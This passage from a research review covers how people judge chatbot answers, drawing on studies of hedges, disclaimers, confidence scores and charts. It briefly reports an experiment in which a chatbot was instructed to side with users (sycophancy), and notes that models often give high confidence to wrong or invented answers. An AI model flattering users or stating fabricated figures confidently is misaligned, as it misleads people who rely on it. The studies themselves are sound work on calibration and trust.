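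### What readers made of ordinary answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both gaps with 301 people in the United States. Some saw multiple-choice questions from a standard test covering 57 subjects, with answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw short-answer trivia questions, with answers from a version of GPT-4o.

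For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. They used the probability of the chosen letter as the internal probability. For the trivia questions, they asked the model for an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". They picked about 350 questions for each model, spread fairly evenly from low to high internal probability.

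Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations.

| Model and questions | Answers that were right | Model's AUC | Readers' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
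| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but readers got little of this information. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly by being too high. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better.

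The overestimate may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, which probably lowered their accuracy. Readers who expected the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated it here, even if they judged the models correctly in general. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

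In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The rest of the explanation was long, short or missing. For GPT-3.5, the full explanations had median lengths of 115, 34 and 9 words.

People believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and believed answers with no explanation least. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Steyvers and colleagues suspect that readers took length as a sign of quality. Ward managers may similarly have taken the reasons attached to scheduling advice as reassurance.

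The opening phrase strongly affected readers' estimates, which rose with each step up in stated confidence. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". Every share in the results is a multiple of 4%, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses. People also interpret such phrases differently, as they do with "likely" in climate reports.

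Up to this point the wording was unrelated to the model's internal probability, because the researchers had shown every question in all nine versions to different people. To estimate the effect of matched wording, they reanalysed only the responses where the wording happened to fit the probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In these responses, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its internal probability. Someone who did might learn to rely on the phrases more, or might stop noticing them.

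The matched wording did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, though outside the experiment they could have looked up the answer.

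### "I'm not sure, but" in medical answers

In a 2023 experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and made small edits, and half of them were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

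| What participants saw | Final answer matched the system's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 78% | 68% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. However, the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the advantage of the first person is uncertain. People were less inclined to use the system again after seeing first-person hedges than after seeing impersonal ones. They more often attributed first-person hedges to the system's own limitations, and impersonal hedges to a hard question or conflicting sources.

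Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. The gain in accuracy must have come from people taking more care. People in the first-person group were more likely to search the internet after a hedged answer than after an unhedged one. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer without a hedge, they were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the group that saw no hedges at all, so hedges on some answers seem to have made them warier of the others.

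Extra care helped participants partly because the system was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by about 8 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the system was right. If the effects stayed the same for a system that was right 90% of the time, first-person hedges placed at random would lower readers' overall accuracy by about 2 points, and impersonal hedges would lower it by about 9. These estimates are imprecise, but they show why hedges that help people use an unreliable system could reduce their accuracy when the system is usually right.

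### A caveat on every answer

Many chatbots display a fixed notice that they can make mistakes. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry the notice, a reader who already knows the error rate learns nothing from it. If the chatbot instead put a caveat on 30 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, half of the answers with a caveat would be wrong, compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%).

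In general, the odds that an answer is wrong, once the reader has seen a caveat, are

odds before the caveat × (share of wrong answers with a caveat / share of right answers with a caveat).

When every chatbot answer carries the same caveat, the caveat appears on 100% of both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't change the odds that a particular answer is wrong. It can still correct a reader who believes that chatbots never err, and may lower that reader's trust in all answers to a more realistic level, but it can't help anyone decide which answer to check.

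Fixed notices may not lower trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust and the wish to use it again, but did not significantly change whether people thought they were in the right or planned to make amends.

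The contrast in the title is less clear than it sounds. The explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09. Only the first result was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The data are compatible with a reduction in that belief of up to 0.2, more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings had little effect, but they may not have been completely useless. They hardly changed people's plans to make amends.

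*PaperTrail* (2026) describes a similar split between trust and behaviour. Its interface showed 26 participants the evidence behind a model's claims about research papers. They trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not detectably change.

A disclaimer may also increase trust if readers take it as a sign of honesty. One respondent to a small survey in Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026) said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence. It is hard to tell from the survey's figures how common this reaction is. The 52 respondents rated a disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 out of 5 when it was in bold, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

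### Confidence scores

A confidence score that varies from answer to answer can help readers judge which answers are more likely to be right, which a fixed notice can't do. But readers have to understand the score, and it has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked eight chatbot users what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

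The same researchers then showed each of 5,151 Americans one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some screenshots included a confidence indicator, such as a "high" or "low" label, a figure of 85% or 30%, or a sentence of hedged or confident wording beside the sources. People rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. This small difference was about the same for right and wrong answers.

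The experiment could not have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers showed high confidence as often with wrong answers as with right ones. It does show that a confidence indicator slightly influences readers even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Once readers learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

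Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used uncertainty scores from a model, GPT-4o mini. Like Kim and colleagues, they gave people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. The 192 participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded according to their uncertainty.

Participants' own answers were no more accurate with any version of the scores (62% to 65%) than without them (66%). Without scores, participants agreed with 83% of the AI's right answers and 52% of its wrong ones. With one score for the whole answer, they agreed with 77% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so there is no sign that the score helped them tell the two apart. They became less confident in their own answers, but not significantly less confident in the AI's.

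The more detailed versions had side effects. People who saw scores for each reasoning step opened the links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people without scores. They also searched the internet less, possibly because the scores made them feel that the answer had already been checked. Shaded words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.

Inaccurate confidence scores may explain some of this. Villavicencio and colleagues used the scores a model actually produced and did not select answers with accurate ones, because they wanted to reflect how models behave, and models often give high confidence to wrong answers. More accurate scores might have helped more.

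### Hedges in the right place

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared well-placed hedges with hedges that relied on the model's own uncertainty, to separate the effect of a hedge from how well it is placed. Their 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. Most participants could not see the board and had to judge from the model's message whether it had picked the right piece, which it had on only 36% of the moves.

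| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The description helped because people could compare it with the instruction. When hedges appeared only on wrong moves, people got better at telling the two apart and did about as well as another group who could see the board. But the researchers could place these hedges only because they knew the correct pieces.

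Hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty mostly made people less trusting. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges were hardly better placed than random ones. People accepted the 13 right moves 49% of the time when they were hedged, and 87% of the time when the same moves had only a description.

The model's uncertainty failed to flag many errors because it reflected only some kinds of difficulty. It rose when instructions were vague, but barely changed when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, even though this raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. The model was often almost as confident when it chose a look-alike as when it chose the correct piece.

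Models do better on factual questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts their AUC at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic ones. Even so, it estimates that a model with a 25% error rate would have to discard over half of its right answers to bring the rate down to 5%. If the model instead hedged the answers it would otherwise discard, about 39 of every 100 answers would have no hedge, and 2 of those would be wrong. The other 61 would be hedged, and 23 of those would be wrong. Readers could then mainly check the 61, which is much better than a notice on all 100. But most of the hedged answers would be right, so readers who rejected them all would lose more than they gained.

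### Charts from hedged text

People also use language models to turn text into charts, and the charts can leave out the text's hedges. Given the phrase "nearly 70,000 square meters", most systems draw a bar that ends at exactly 70,000. UncertaintyVis, the system by Zhang and colleagues, gives the bar a wiggly top and labels it "~70,000". They based the system on 211 uncertain expressions from 12 documents, including news articles, academic papers and reports.

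In the matching tests, the 12 participants found the right text for a chart 85% of the time and the right chart for a text 76% of the time. Matching is easier than interpretation because someone who sees both can look for the chart that looks odd, so the results don't show how a reader would interpret a wiggly bar alone. "Nearly 70,000" also means slightly less than 70,000, but neither the wiggle nor the "~" shows whether the value is above or below that number.

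Participants tended to find documents with the charts less demanding to read than plain text, though with so few people this was only a trend. No group read the documents with ordinary charts, so the effect of the wiggly edges is unknown, and any chart might have made the reading easier.

These charts preserve uncertainty about the size of a number, but not about whether the number is true. If a chatbot invents a floor area and writes "nearly 70,000 square meters", the chart will show the invented figure with a deliberately imprecise edge, which might make a reader trust it more.
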